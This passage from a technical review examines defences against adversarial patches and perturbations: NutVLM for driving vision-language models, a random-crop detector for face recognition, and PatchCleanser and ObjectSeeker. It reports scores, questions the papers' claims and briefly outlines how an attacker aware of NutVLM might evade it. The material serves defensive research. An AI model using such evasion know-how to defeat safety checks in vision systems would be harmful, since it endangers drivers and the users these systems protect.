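2. If the errors are small and scattered, the system treats the picture as clean. If they are concentrated in one connected region, it assumes there is a patch, and otherwise that a perturbation covers the whole picture.
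3. The system paints over a patch in grey. For a perturbation of the whole picture, it leaves the picture as it is and adds corrective words to the driving model's instructions.

A search using CLIP finds the corrective words. It moves the embedding of the original instruction towards the embedding of the picture, then finds words in the driving model's vocabulary that match the result. The words needn't form a sentence, and one example in the paper consists of run-together fragments followed by exclamation marks.

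Peng and colleagues tested this on Dolphins at four attack strengths. Their scores for whole-image perturbations combine accuracy, similarity to reference answers and a language model's rating, while their scores for patches use only the language model's rating.

| Attack strength | Whole picture, no defence | Whole picture, NutVLM | Patch, no defence | Patch, NutVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45.0 | 46.8 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
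| 1 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 43.6 | 45.0 | 52.4 | 56.9 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 44.6 | 51.1 | 56.1 |
| 4 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 53.6 |

Painting over patches seems to help, since the gain is much larger under attack than without one. The corrective words are less convincing as a defence because they raise the score most when there is no attack, so they may simply be a slightly better prompt. The 4.89% improvement in the paper's abstract is the sum of the average gains in the two tests, 1.06 and 3.83 points, not the improvement in either one.

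The detector correctly sorted 71.9% of the driving examples into its three categories. The system processed 0.44 frames per second with corrective words and 0.46 without them, so the words add little delay. But at 0.44 frames per second, a car going 50 km/h travels about 32 metres between frames, which makes the whole system far too slow for driving.

The paper calls its main attack adaptive, but it is adapted to driving models, not to NutVLM. An attacker who knew the defence could try to spread a patch's reconstruction errors more evenly so that the system doesn't paint over it. They could also attack the CLIP encoder that guides the corrective words. The search for those words moves the instruction towards the altered picture's embedding, so a wrong embedding may produce a wrong correction. Without tests of such attacks, NutVLM's robustness has not been established.

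### Detecting patterns on a face

Xie, Luo and Lu (2023) attacked their own defence in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*. The defence cuts each photograph into nine rectangles at randomly chosen lines, enlarges them, and uses a network to check each one for part of an adversarial pattern. If the network flags any rectangle, the system rejects the photograph. An attacker must therefore fool the network on every rectangle that contains part of the pattern, without knowing where the cuts will be.

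The tests used photographs of 526 people, with patterns on the forehead (the "hat" attack) or on glasses. Each pattern had to fool the face recognition network ArcFace, and in the harder tests it also had to fool the detector. The table shows the share of attacks that got past the detector. In the middle row, the attacker knows the method but has to use a different network as a surrogate, and the ranges cover three networks.

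| What the attacker knows about the detector | Whole photograph: hat, glasses | Nine equal pieces: hat, glasses | Nine random pieces: hat, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| The method | 9–47%, 3–19% | 0%, 0–0.1% | 0–4%, 0–0.6% |
| The method and the weights | 100%, 99% | 95%, 69% | 59%, 37% |

In the last row, the ordinary detector is useless and only the random cuts offer much protection, although all three detectors look perfect in the first row. The detectors with random cuts seldom reject genuine users, since they accepted at least 98.7% of normal photographs.

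The 59% and 37% are probably not the worst case. The loss has a coefficient that sets how much the attack is optimised to fool the detector, and Xie and colleagues kept it at 0.001 in the test with known weights. When they raised it to 0.1 in a test where the attacker knew only the method, the share of glasses attacks that got through rose from 0.6% to 9.1%. Repeated attempts would further improve an attacker's chances.

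Xie and colleagues added the patterns to the photographs digitally. A printed pattern would be less precise, which could make it harder to fool both networks at once, but they didn't test this.

### What can be guaranteed against patches?

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) devised a well-known one for image classifiers, *PatchCleanser*. Its principle is that if a mask hides the whole patch, the patch can't influence the answer. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the method tries masks everywhere:

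1. Choose a set of masks so that at least one of them fully covers a patch of the assumed size, wherever it lies.
2. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in the set to it in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no label passes this test, return the majority label.

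The guarantee covers every picture that, before any attack, the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a turtle as a rifle under most masks. One mask hides the patch completely, which gives the same image as putting that mask on the unaltered picture, so the classifier outputs "turtle". It still outputs "turtle" whatever second mask is added, so step 3 returns the right label. A mask that gives a wrong label can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the label back to "turtle".

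On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. It reduces accuracy only slightly but needs a lot of computation. With 36 masks, it classifies every picture at least 36 times, and checking the guarantee for one picture can take 666 classifications.

An adaptive attack can't break the guarantee as long as the code is correct, because the proof holds for every pattern the patch could contain. But the guarantee doesn't cover the other 38% of pictures, larger patches or a faint perturbation of the whole picture. The adversarial glasses that Sharif and colleagues wore took up about 6.5% of the picture, more than three times the assumed area, and a billboard can fill even more of a camera's view as a car approaches.

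Xiang and colleagues extended the idea to object detection in *ObjectSeeker* (2023), which guarantees for some objects that a patch can't hide them. Accuracy on unaltered pictures drops by only about one percentage point. The guarantee doesn't cover appearing attacks, which are probably the greater threat to cars that remember signs.

The method doesn't carry over easily to captions or free-text answers, because it checks whether the answers under different masks agree, and correct captions can differ in wording. The defender would have to decide which differences in wording matter, and any guarantee would depend on how sound that decision was.
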